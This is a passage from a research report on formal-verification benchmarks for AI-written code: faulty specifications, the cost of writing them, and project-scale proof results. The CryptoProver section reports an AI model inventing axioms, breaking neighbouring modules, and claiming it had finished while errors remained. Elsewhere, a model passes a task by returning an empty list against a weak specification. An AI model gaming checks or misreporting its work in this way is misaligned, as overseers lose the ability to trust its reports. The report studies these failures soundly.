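| Vericoding | At most 125 solved tasks | Reading by hand | About 9% too weak, another 15% poorly translated |
| VeriContest | 1,006 specifications, before release | Deliberately wrong outputs | 60 (6.0%) too weak |
| Vero | 2,705 specifications, before release | Proofs that a specification can't hold | 38 (1.4%), plus 6 contradictory groups |

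The percentages aren't directly comparable, because each method finds some kinds of mistake and misses others.

### Ways to test a specification

The simplest test uses an input whose right answer is known. The precondition should allow the input, and the postcondition should accept the answer. If either check fails, the specification or the test is wrong. For example, a sorting specification that requires each element to be "smaller than" the next, instead of "no larger than" it, rejects [1, 2, 2], the correct answer for [2, 1, 2].

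A specification that is too weak passes this test, so the tester must also supply wrong answers. LeetProof, a system by Feng and colleagues for generating verified programs, does this by trying random outputs and small changes to the right answer. It flips "true" to "false", adds a small amount to a number, or inserts, deletes or changes an element of a list. If the postcondition accepts any of these wrong answers, it is too weak.

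Their example is the function from the first section that decides whether an array was in order before somebody rotated it. Its draft postcondition used "implies" where it needed "if and only if", and so let a program always answer "false":

| Array | Has the property? | Output | "True" implies the property | "True" if and only if the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] | yes | true | accepted | accepted |
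| [1, 2, 3] | yes | false | accepted | rejected |
| [2, 1, 3] | no | true | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 1, 3] | no | false | accepted | accepted |

LeetProof tested the draft specification on the array [1, 2, 3] with the correct answer changed to "false", and the draft still accepted the wrong answer. Testing only [2, 1, 3] would have missed the mistake, because the draft handles that array correctly.

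The draft's precondition was also wrong. It required more than one element, so a program could return anything for a one-element array. The test on [1, 2, 3] couldn't reveal this, but a test on a one-element array would.

Changing the output only works as a check if each input has a single right answer. If a list sorted by surname includes two people named Smith, swapping them gives another right answer, so the check would raise a false alarm.

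Shuvendu Lahiri proposed in 2024 to check specifications with a proof instead of searching for wrong answers. The verifier receives the specification and one test, without a program, and must prove the test can't fail. For sorting, it would assume the result is in order and a rearrangement of [3, 1, 2], then prove the result is [1, 2, 3]. If the rearrangement clause is missing, the proof fails, because the result could be the empty list.

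A successful proof rules out every wrong output for that input, while a search rules out only the ones it tries. But a failed proof may only mean that the solver stopped without finding an answer. Feng and colleagues tried this method in Lean and found that even simple proofs took a lot of resources. They also report that ATLAS, a system that generates verified Dafny code, attempts similar proofs that are often too hard for its solver.

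If a correct program *f* already exists, a verifier can compare it with the specification on every allowed input *x* and every possible output *y*:

the postcondition accepts *y* for *x* ⇔ *y* = *f*(*x*)

*VeriEquivBench*, by Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), proposes an equivalence score for judging verifiable code without a reference answer. A program and its specification are equivalent if the program meets the specification and the specification allows no other result. This check can't expose a mistake that the program and the specification share, for example if one model misread the task and then wrote both. It also wrongly rejects specifications that should allow several results, such as sorting by surname, where people with the same surname can appear in any order.

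### VERINA and CLEVER

Feng and colleagues ran the known-answer and changed-output tests on both benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own test cases. Running on a laptop without a language model, the tests found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER within a day. Finding the VERINA problems took nine minutes.

For VERINA, LeetProof also wrote its own specifications from the English descriptions of 188 tasks, and an AI prover called Aristotle tried to prove each one equivalent to the benchmark's. It succeeded for 150. The LeetProof team read the other 38 pairs and attributed 16 of the differences to errors in the benchmark and five to errors in LeetProof's specifications. The remaining 17 came from harmless differences in preconditions or from ambiguous descriptions. The comparison took about eight hours and raised the number of faulty VERINA specifications found from 13 to 16.

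| Problem | VERINA | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition too weak | 12 | 16 |
| Postcondition wrong, or possibly wrong | 4 | 1 |
| Reference program wrong | 0 | 1 |

These counts are probably too low. Two specifications with the same mistake are equivalent, so both specifications could be wrong in some of the 150 matching pairs. VERINA has been public since 2025, and a model that saw it in training might repeat its mistakes. By April 2026, VERINA's developers had fixed 15 of the 16 problems and were reviewing the last. CLEVER's developers had acknowledged all 18 but hadn't yet released fixes.

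Feng and colleagues identify the defective tasks only by number, but Bursuc and colleagues print a faulty specification from CLEVER in full. The task is to return the numbers in a list in increasing order, without repeats. The postcondition requires the result to be in order, and also requires the following for every number *x*:

*x* is in the result ⇔ (*x* is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result)

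The writer apparently meant that the result should contain the same numbers as the input, each once. But if *x* is missing from the result, both sides are false and the condition holds, even if *x* is in the input. For the input [5, 3, 5], the specification accepts the right answer [3, 5], but also [3], [5] and the empty list. It rejects [3, 3, 5] and [3, 4, 5]. A language model solved the task with a program that always returns the empty list.

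This task doesn't seem to be among the 18 that Feng and colleagues list, although the two papers may number the tasks differently. CLEVER's developers may have fixed the error by then, or the random tests may have missed it. To report that the postcondition accepts the empty list, a tester must confirm a condition for every whole number, which random testing can't do unless the tool finds a limit on the range to check.

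A second real defect comes from VeriContest, whose developers caught it before release. The task is to find the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array, or return [−1, −1] if the target is absent. The original postcondition also accepted [−9, −8], apparently because it had rules for −1 and for real positions but none that excluded other negative numbers.

Xie and colleagues tested the postconditions against wrong outputs. To produce these, they had a language model write five plausible but faulty solutions to each problem, used a tool to make small changes to the correct code, and altered correct outputs directly. A program called Post2Exe converted 85% of the postconditions into executable checks, and the team reviewed the rest by hand. Human experts had already reviewed every specification, but sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong output, so reading a specification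 is evidently not a reliable way to find what it omits.

### Vericoding, by hand

Bursuc and colleagues checked their collection of 10,868 tasks by reading five randomly chosen solutions for each language and source. Eight sources cover three languages and a ninth, FVAPPS, covers only Lean, so they read at most 125 solutions. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated, or roughly 11 and 19 tasks. If we treat these solutions as a simple random sample, the true rates could plausibly be 5% to 15% for weak specifications and 10% to 23% for poor translations.

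The sample gives every source the same weight, although APPS has about eleven times as many Lean tasks as BigNum. It also contains only solved tasks, so it can't include a specification that no program can meet, and it probably overrepresents weak specifications, which are easier to satisfy.

Bursuc and colleagues report no problems in Dafny apart from redundant lemmas. In Verus, many specifications were weak because a language model had translated them badly. In Lean, some were already weak in the original source.

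One of the bad translations began as a Dafny task about a grid of numbers. Its precondition relies on helper functions, such as one that splits a text into lines, but the Dafny file doesn't define them. The model that translated the task into Verus made up definitions under which splitting any text into lines gives the single line "dummy", and every input is valid.

Bursuc and colleagues argue that such specifications still make valid tasks, though not the intended ones. This is a reasonable defence if the score measures only whether a model can satisfy a formal text, but not if people read the score as the share of real programming problems the model has solved.

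### Vero's proofs that a task is impossible

When no program can meet a specification, an ordinary benchmark still marks the AI agent as failing. Vero, the set of multi-file Lean projects, lets the agent submit a proof that the task is defective. In the formulas below, *impl* is a complete set of implementations for a project's functions, each specification *S* is a condition on such a set, and *canonical* is the reference code.

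| What the agent proves | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬(*S*₁(*canonical*) ∧ … ∧ *S*ₙ(*canonical*)) | The reference code breaks at least one specification |
| ¬∃ *impl*: *S*(*impl*) | No code can meet the specification *S* |
| For a group *G*: each *S* in *G* has some *impl* with *S*(*impl*), but no single *impl* meets every *S* in *G* | Each specification is possible alone, but together they contradict each other |

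The first kind of proof applies when the project supplies the code and the agent only has to prove it correct. The others apply when the agent also writes the code.

A project that handles security certificates had contradictory specifications for a function that reads one character of Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The function must return a value for ordinary characters, "padding" for the sign =, and "invalid" for anything else. Computers represent characters as numbers, and = is 61. One specification required "padding" for 61, while another required "invalid" for every number between 57 (the character 9) and 65 (the character A), so no function could satisfy both. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but GPT-5.5 proved it with a short argument. The corrected specification excludes 61 from the range of invalid characters.

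During development, Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 defective specifications in 9 of Vero's 43 projects, as well as the 6 contradictory groups. Eighteen of the 38 came from mistranslated definitions, 16 of them in one project. Another 17 lacked a condition on their inputs. For example, three of these required an operation on two lists of bits to return a list as long as the first. The reference code stops at the end of the shorter list, so for [1, 0, 1] and [1] it returns one bit instead of three. The repaired specifications apply only to lists of equal length.

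The developers fixed all the defects before they measured any scores. Four other specifications in the same project compared counts of bits, and one of the two auditing agents rejected the first attempt to fix them, which was also wrong. The developers then proved that the reference code meets the repaired specifications. They left some other projects out of Vero because they hadn't brought them up to standard, so the 38 defects probably understate how flawed the original translations were.

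Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found 30, with 25 in common. If the two had searched independently, this overlap would suggest about 40 defects in all, including two that both missed. But agents tend to find the same easy defects, so the real number is probably higher.

The mechanism can't detect a specification that is too weak. The reference code meets such a specification, and nothing contradicts it, so none of the three proofs exists. The CLEVER postcondition that accepts the empty list would pass this audit. So would most of the other defects that Feng and colleagues found in VERINA and CLEVER, because 28 of the 34 were weak postconditions. An agent also has little reason to look for weak specifications, because they make its task easier. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism can't show that a specification is correct or complete. They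 rely on human review for that, and compare specifications from Dafny, Verus and Rocq projects with the originals.

### What a defect does to a score

The effect depends on what the model has to write:

| Defect in the reference specification | Model writes code and proof | Model writes the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Score too high | Score too low |
| Too strong | Score too low | Score too low |

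The right-hand column applies to benchmarks that compare the model's specification with a reference, as VERINA and CLEVER do. A model that correctly specified the task of removing repeats would fail in CLEVER, because the model's specification would reject the empty list and the reference accepts it. The same mistake in a reference can therefore raise a model's score on one part of a benchmark and lower it on another.

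Defects of this size could change the order of models with similar scores. The 2025 Lean results of Bursuc and colleagues, converted from percentages into tasks, show how close some of those scores were:

| Model | VERINA (189 tasks) | CLEVER (161 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 27 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 5 |

On VERINA, six tasks separate first place from fourth, and 16 specifications were defective. On CLEVER, all nine models together solved 13 tasks, fewer than the 16 whose postconditions were too weak. At least one of the 13 was a real success, GPT-5's program for the sequence in which each term is the sum of the previous four, but at least one other was a program that just returned the empty list. Bursuc and colleagues published the outcome of every attempt, so anyone could recompute the rankings without the defective tasks.

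Large differences between scores are less likely to be caused by faulty specifications. The known defects on VERINA amount to 8.5 percentage points, so they can't account for the rise from 59% to 72% that *P³* reports there. The gap between Verus and Dafny in the Vericoding results also looks too large for faulty specifications alone to explain. An automatic scan flagged 177 of the 2,166 Verus tasks for problems with ghost types, which exist only in specifications and proofs. If all 177 were impossible, leaving them out would raise the Verus result from 44% to 48%, compared with 82% for Dafny.

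Defects matter more when a benchmark gives credit only for complete projects. The 38 defects in Vero affected 1.4% of its specifications but 21% of its projects. Without the repairs, no agent could have proved the supplied code correct in more than 34 of the 43 projects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both completed the project about lists of bits, which was impossible to complete before its repair.

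Impossible specifications also limit how high any score can go, which matters more as models improve. VeriContest doesn't seem to have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 completed every proof in one version of the benchmark, so every program in that version meets its specification. But this isn't evidence that the specifications are strong enough, since a correct program also meets a weak one.

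## What does a specification cost to write, and can AI models write it?

For large systems verified before language models could help, the proof cost far more than the specification. The developers of seL4, CompCert and IronFleet reported enough detail to compare the two:

| System | Specification | Code | Proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel (2009) | 4,900 lines | 8,700 lines | about 200,000 lines, with libraries | about 20 person-years for the proof |
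| CompCert compiler (2009) | about 4,200 lines | about 5,900 lines | about 32,000 lines | about 3 person-years in all |
| IronFleet (2015) | 34 lines for IronKV, 85 for IronRSL | about 5,100 lines | about 39,000 lines | about 3.7 person-years in all |

CompCert's specification consists of the definitions of all the languages the compiler uses. IronRSL, IronFleet's other system, keeps copies of a service on several machines. IronFleet's specifications look very short partly because the count covers only the top layer and leaves out the model of the network.

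seL4 shows the split most clearly. Klein and colleagues wrote the abstract specification in about four person-months. The proof took 11 person-years for seL4 itself and about nine more for general tools and libraries. When Tom's Hardware writes that seL4 "purportedly took twenty years to prove", it seems to confuse years with person-years.

The specification took more than four person-months of work, because the proof work also included correcting it. The first of the two refinement proofs led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed mistakes in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

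If AI cut the 11 person-years of proof work to a hundredth, or about 1.3 person-months, the specification's share of the combined effort would rise from 3% to 75%. By this argument, writing the specification would become the limit on what people can verify.

### Signal in half a day for under $500

Proofs may already be this cheap. According to a late 2026 press report in Inc. Russia, an AI tool verified the Signal messenger's protocol in half a day for less than $500, while a similar job had previously taken three specialists five months.

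*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic Signal uses for its keys. The work did not cover the Signal protocol itself.

People also wrote the most important part of the specification. They supplied the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, the definitions of the mathematical objects, and a library of arithmetic facts with 48 axioms. They also chose the order in which to prove the modules. Claude Fable 5 then wrote the specifications of the internal steps and all the proofs in 11.4 hours, for $466.99.

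Letting a model write internal specifications is much safer than letting it write public ones. Suppose an internal function reduces a large number modulo a prime, and the model's postcondition requires only that the result be small. The proof of the public function that calls it then fails, because the caller needs the result to equal the input modulo the prime. A public function has no such caller inside the library, so a proof against a weak specification succeeds and nothing exposes the weakness.

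Sun and colleagues say the five months and the 11.4 hours aren't directly comparable. The five months are calendar time, while the 11.4 hours were counted only after people had supplied everything listed above. The $467 also doesn't include the cost of the earlier runs from which the team learned how to build the system.

In those runs, an early version had to fill in 1,178 missing proofs without changing any specifications. After 52 hours and $1,452, it reported success on 97.1% of the work. An audit found that 11 proofs relied on axioms the model had invented and that 5 others had broken neighbouring modules. According to one invented axiom, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve.

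The prompt had forbidden both kinds of cheating, but an automatic check enforced only the rule against changing the specification under proof. That rule held in all 451 rounds. The final system also checks the other rules automatically. When the team gave the same model the final task without these checks and tools, it stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported that it had finished, although seven errors remained.

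### Has the specification become the limit?

In Sun and colleagues' second experiment, people turned the internet standard for ChaCha20, an encryption method, into a formal specification and validated it. Claude Opus 4.8 then proved an existing Rust implementation correct in 15 minutes for $4.14, which doesn't include the cost of the people's work on the specification. Sun and colleagues call writing such specifications "the last major human task".

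Google DeepMind's proof about libsignal has a similar division of labour. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents wrote more than three million lines of proof. The press figure is about twice that. By either count, the 26,000 lines that people must trust are less than 1% of the total. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol* says that earlier verification of parts of Signal's code sped up the work, and that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the work cost.

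Less familiar proofs still need human effort. Lean FRO describes how Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. With Claude's help, he produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repairs, but Sergey had to find the new proof strategies himself, and the one for function calls took two days.

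Automating proofs also removes a human check on the specification. Klein and colleagues changed seL4's abstract specification about 300 times because people working on the proof noticed problems. An AI agent can report some such problems, and CryptoProver stops work on a module if the agent gives a machine-checked example in which the code and specification disagree. But as with Vero, the agent has little reason to report a specification that is too weak.

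The argument also assumes that people write the specifications. If models can do that too, the cost that remains is checking what they wrote.

### From a description to a specification

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces. An agent receives the English description and must write the precondition and postcondition in Verus, and it can test drafts on a few sample cases. The benchmark then turns the finished specification into a program and runs it on hidden tests, including "hacks", which are inputs that competitors designed to break each other's solutions.

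The hidden tests look for four kinds of mistake. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate them with a function that must return the first position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if it is absent:

| Mistake | Test that exposes it | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | It excludes the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A program may return anything for this input |
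| The precondition checks only the length | It allows the unsorted input [3, 2, 3] | Correct programs may fail, because binary search needs sorted input |
| The postcondition allows only positions in the array | It rejects the right answer −1 for the number 24 in the first array | No program can pass |
| The postcondition doesn't require the first position | It accepts 3 for the number 20, although the answer is 1 | Wrong programs pass |

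Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. The other leading models reached 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models reached 21.5% to 25.5%. These rates are probably somewhat too high, since adding more tests, and more varied ones, steadily lowered the measured success. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

Contest problems state their requirements unusually carefully. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares such problems with work on real projects, using 2,494 LeetCode problems and 500 reported faults in 12 widely used Python projects. Its specifications are Python functions that check inputs and results while a program runs, so no proofs are needed.

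For each fault, the model receives the report, the relevant code, and the names and parameters of the functions that the fix changed. Its specification must accept the repaired program's behaviour in an average of about 120 tests per task, and reject the faulty program's behaviour in the tests that trigger the fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 15 models, succeeding on 20.2% of tasks. This score is low even though the requirement is fairly easy, since a specification can pass by excluding one known fault and leaving much other behaviour unspecified. Most errors involved dependencies on other parts of the project.

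Chen and colleagues also found that models wrote correct code more often than correct specifications, as Xie and colleagues did with VeriContest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in 2025, so current models may do better. Neither benchmark covers concurrent or hardware-facing code.

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied how to score specifications written by AI models. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups on the 350 tasks of VERINA and CLEVER. Depending on the set-up, Lean accepted the specifications for 85% to 96% of the VERINA tasks and 69% to 90% of the CLEVER tasks. Lean's acceptance shows only that a specification is well-formed.

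To show what other scores can miss, Nair and colleagues wrote a specification whose postcondition accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one in the tests. But its precondition excluded every required input, so a program could satisfy the specification without doing anything useful on those inputs. The example doesn't show how often models write such specifications.

### When the model has already seen the code

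Many tools give the model finished code and ask for a specification that the code meets. The verifier's acceptance is then weak evidence of a good specification, because code can meet a specification that requires almost nothing.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 Java specifications that the verifier OpenJML had accepted, nearly all written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In another check, 5.6% came with code that the model had changed. Only 35.6% held on most valid runs and also rejected most wrong outputs.

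One example is a method that swaps upper and lower case, so that "a" becomes "A", and returns any other character unchanged. The model's postcondition requires only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter, so it would accept "Q" for "a". It requires nothing for other characters, and the precondition excludes valid inputs such as "+". OpenJML accepted this specification.

Houdini, an older tool that doesn't use a language model, had the highest acceptance rate. It starts with a large set of claims from templates and deletes every claim the verifier refutes until the rest pass, so it is bound to score well on acceptance. On the easier of two sets of Java methods, it reached 94.2%, compared with 68.3% for the best language-model set-up.

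Misu and colleagues also built a tool that scores the precondition and postcondition separately, each in both directions, and gave the scores to coding agents as feedback. All three agents then wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests the agents hadn't seen.

Code that is itself wrong causes further trouble. Suppose a function should return the largest number in an array but returns the last one. For [3, 7, 5], it returns 5 instead of 7. A model that sees both the requirement and the code might write any of these postconditions:

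| Postcondition | Accepts 7? | Accepts 5? | Verifier's result for the faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is the largest element | yes | no | rejected |
| The result is an element of the array | yes | yes | accepted |
| The result is the last element | no | yes | accepted |

Only the first describes the requirement. The second is too weak, and the third copies the fault.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models in October on 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote specifications from the English requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. All three sometimes wrote specifications that faulty programs satisfied, either because the specification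 was too weak or because it copied the program's error.

The researchers also had models work out the conditions from the requirement alone, before seeing the code. This and other prompting methods didn't fully solve the problem. The formal method was worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than a language model that reasoned through the program in English. The verifier can't help with this because it has no access to the requirement.

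### Who reads the specification

Someone must therefore compare the specification with what the user wants, and specifications can be long. DeepMind's Signal work has 26,000 trusted lines, more than twice the number of lines of C in seL4. Expert readers also miss flaws, as with the 60 weak postconditions in VeriContest.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026), by two researchers at Meta, proposes that people read plain English instead. The method extracts a description from a programmer's conversation with a coding agent and from the resulting code, then has a second agent rebuild the program from the description alone. If the new program behaves like the old one, the description is probably detailed enough.

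On 72 changes from one company, the rebuilt programs scored 5.06 out of 6 on average, and 5.74 after the system improved the descriptions. The descriptions were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes. One description, for a tool that deletes leftover records, specified separate codes for a failed read and a failed delete. The programmer's summary didn't, and the program rebuilt from it merged the two cases.

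The method has two weaknesses. Language models acting as judges produce part of the score, and the description comes partly from the finished code, so it can record a mistake as intended behavior. Paltenghi and Chandra plan to study whether programmers will adopt such descriptions for review. A verifier can't check an English description, so a reviewer who approves one must still trust its translation into a formal version.

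### Upkeep

A proof needs maintenance after any change to the code, and sometimes even when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a memory-copying program that Ochem had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the prover searches differently and could no longer find the proof. Ochem estimated that the repair would take several days and postponed it for years. A coding agent repaired the proof in about an hour, then reworked it so that it passed with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells SPARK.

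Changing what the software does takes more work. When the seL4 team added interrupts and page tables for Arm processors, the design and code took several person-months and the new proofs took 1.5 to 2 person-years. AI agents should reduce the proof work most. The design work includes deciding what the kernel should do, and someone must also write those decisions into the specification.

DeepMind's theorems cover one compiled version of libsignal, so a new release requires redoing at least part of the proof. If the release only makes the code faster, the security specification can stay the same, and agents may be able to repair the proof without help. A new feature may need a new security goal, and the old proof won't show that one is missing.

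Sun and colleagues call the maintainability of AI-written proofs a pressing open question. CryptoProver's proofs had about half as many lines as the human ones but were organised quite differently. More than half of the model's 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the human version, so programmers who know the old proof would have to learn the new one. Inc. Russia reports that Apple is cautious about updating its verified cryptographic library because each audit takes so long.

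### Optimists and doubters

Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, quotes Clark Barrett of &Truth as saying, "It is possible to do something that was not possible before." The CryptoProver paper lists &Truth as an affiliation for both Barrett and Sun. Ilya Sergey, now the company's chief scientist, compares verification to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge. He says the methods have long existed, but programmers struggled to apply them at scale.

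Ochem writes that AI is removing "one of the remaining obstacles to making it an industry standard". His example supports this for maintaining existing software, since the agent started with a specification, a working program and an old proof. Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind is more cautious about new software. According to The Indian Express, he told Wired that there is "a long distance to go" before the method scales to all the world's software.

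Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, objects that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or user mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and that its own tests then found more faults in the verified code. Fonseca and colleagues also found bugs in verified distributed systems. Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, but his objection would apply however cheap proofs became.

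June Andronick and Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft warn that if AI writes the specifications too, developers may feel safe when they aren't, and that no verification system can yet replace checking by people. The Java and C studies support the warning, because in both the verifier accepted specifications that a careful reader would have rejected.

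## Do formally graded tasks measure real programming ability?

Most scores so far come from tasks about one short function. Programmers usually work on projects with many files, where a function depends on code that other people wrote and a change in one place can break code elsewhere. Several benchmarks published since December 2025 take their tasks from such projects.

### Proofs from eight Rust systems

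*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) takes 849 functions from eight Rust projects that experts had verified in Verus. The projects include a Verus version of IronKV, the Kubernetes framework Anvil, a memory allocator, and operating system code from Atmosphere and NRKernel. Each task is a single file containing one function and everything it depends on, with the function's proof deleted. The model must write a new proof without changing the code or the specification.

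The files contain 498 lines of specification on average, compared with 8 to 25 in three earlier Verus sets. Loop invariants make up 24% and 64% of the proofs in two of the earlier sets, but less than 2% in these files, because system code has few loops. Much of the proof work goes into helper lemmas, intermediate claims that the experts proved separately.

The best model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025:

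| Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Average cost with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 849 | 81% | 94% | $13.65 |
| The 460 whose human proofs use helper lemmas | 71% | 92% | not reported |
| The same 460, with the lemmas removed | 57% | 87% | $52 |
| Anvil's 58 controller tasks, with the lemmas removed | 19% | 41% | $96 |

Memory of published proofs probably doesn't explain the 94%. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, whose code wasn't yet public when Anthropic trained these models.

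The standard tasks do give models some help, though, because they keep the statements of the helper lemmas, without proofs, so an expert has already divided the problem into steps. Removing the statements made little difference to Opus 4.5's success overall but raised its costs about fourfold. The exception was Anvil's controller code, where the human-written proofs often establish a stronger claim than the one they need, as with the lock whose invariant also had to describe the lock's variable. Models had trouble finding such claims, and one failed attempt cost more than $500.

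Sonnet 4.5 also completed 33 proofs that Atmosphere's own developers hadn't finished. Ten were in one file, which took 12 minutes and $11. The model flagged five lemmas in the file as misstated, and the experts agreed. According to one lemma, a sequence no longer contains its first element after that element is removed. This is false for [1, 1], so the corrected lemma requires that no element appear twice. The other 23 proofs came from a group of 25 functions. The developers had written most of a proof for 17 of the 25, and the model finished 16 of those when given their work but only 6 from scratch.

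Each task is a single file, so the model doesn't have to find the relevant code. When Yang and colleagues let Sonnet 4.5 work in the full projects, it proved three IronKV functions at 2.2 times the cost. On one of two Atmosphere functions, it used up its token allowance after an hour and more than $40 without finishing. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the other Verus benchmarks also use only standalone tasks, and adds a set of tasks in which some proofs depend on others.

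### Lean theorems and their surroundings

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VeriSoftBench*, collected 500 theorems from 23 Lean projects, such as verified compilers, programming languages and cryptographic circuits. They tested each model in two ways. In one, the prompt contained the definitions and lemmas that the human proof uses. In the other, it contained as much of the whole project as would fit. The results date from February 2026:

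| Model | Only the relevant definitions and lemmas | Whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |

Models succeeded less often when a theorem depended on a longer chain of the project's own definitions. The first column shows a best case, because in real work nobody knows in advance which lemmas the finished proof will use.

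Opus 4.5 proved 94% of the Rust tasks and 31% of the Lean theorems. The Lean theorems may be harder, but the model also had less help with them. On the Rust tasks it worked as an agent that could run the verifier without limit. On the Lean theorems it had eight attempts, each with up to three rounds of repair. Verus's SMT solver also fills in many small steps that a Lean proof has to justify.

Newer models have been tested on an easier subset of 100 theorems, for which the prover is also given the earlier lemmas in the same file. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65 of these in February. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 96 by October, and all 100 with the paper's own agent software. GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same low effort setting, solved 100 when that software ran on OpenAI's Codex and 67 when it ran on OpenCode,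 another coding agent. The score therefore depends on both the model and its agent software. The subset is also too easy to show how these models would do on all 500 theorems.

### Whole projects

In Vero, the set of 43 Lean projects by Ye and colleagues, the model can be asked to write the code as well. Thirty of the projects come from Python libraries and 13 from verified software in Dafny, Verus or Rocq. The developers fixed the data types, the name and type of each function, and 2,705 specifications. The model must write 743 functions and prove every specification, with 90 minutes for each project. These are the results from August 2026:

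| Agent | Specifications proved | Projects completed (of 43) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | 87% | 27 | $2,865 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 65% | 2 | $928 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 8 | $1,983 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 2 | $633 |

A project counts as complete only if the agent proves all its specifications, since any unproved one could hide a bug. The average project has 63. If an agent had an independent 87% chance of proving each specification, it would complete a project of that size about once in 6,500 tries. GPT-5.5 completed 27 projects because its failures were concentrated in a few others. Of the 343 specifications it missed at extra-high effort, 224 were in four projects, on real numbers, floating-point arithmetic, Unicode text and error-correcting codes.

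An agent can also raise its percentage of specifications proved by proving the easy ones in every project. GPT-5.5 at default effort proved more specifications than Opus 4.8 but completed a quarter as many projects. Tripling the spending on GPT-5.5 raised the percentage by about a third and the number of completed projects from 2 to 27. Progress can therefore look gradual when measured by specifications proved and sudden when measured by projects completed.

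The unfinished projects require facts about the whole system that many specifications rely on. No agent proved the savings contract's six specifications about every reachable state of the blockchain. In a project that checks security certificates, the best run proved 112 of 119 specifications, and all eight combinations of agent and task type missed the same seven. Four of those concern names with wildcards, and the other three concern copying fields out of a certificate.

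For example, one specification for a contract that stores deposits in a tree requires that adding a batch of deposits give the same result as adding them one at a time. The obvious proof, which goes through the batch deposit by deposit, gets stuck because nothing guarantees that the contract is still in a valid state after each one. GPT-5.5 succeeded by proving a stronger statement, that after any number of deposits the state is valid, the list of deposits is the expected one, and the tree's height and settings haven't changed. Finding this statement is the same kind of work as finding a loop invariant.

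In the 82 runs that completed a project, helper lemmas typically made up nearly three quarters of the lines of proof, and in 80 of those runs at least one helper lemma helped prove several specifications. Ye and colleagues also measured how long a chain of helper lemmas each specification needed in one of GPT-5.5's complete solutions. The other runs that wrote both code and proof succeeded on 84% of the specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 51% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

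### Libraries with related functions

*P³* introduces Lean4Commit0, a set of tasks based on 108 open-source libraries, most of them in Python. Each task has about five functions and five theorems, and some of the theorems connect several functions. For example, one library searches text for a byte forwards or backwards, and a theorem requires the two searches to agree on whether the byte is there.

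In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 22.2% of the libraries when it planned the program and proof together, and 13.9% when it worked as an ordinary agent with Lean tools. It solved 74.6% of VERINA's single-function tasks with joint planning. Each run had a limit of $30 and three hours, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

An automated process produced the specifications. It compares each one with the original library's behaviour on test inputs, checks that it rejects deliberately broken versions of the library, and has a language model review it. Mistakes can still get through. One task models the settings of Fabric, a Python tool for running commands on other machines. Each setting has a level, and a runtime override should take priority over a default. One theorem requires that after any call that sets a value, looking up the setting returns that value, even if the call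 sets a default and a runtime override already exists.

Suppose someone sets the port to 22 as a runtime override and then to 2222 as a default. The priority rule gives 22, but the first theorem requires 2222. The second theorem covers only the case in which the higher-priority value is set last. A program that always returns the latest value therefore satisfies both theorems, while a program that follows the priority rule fails the first.

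### Correct but slow

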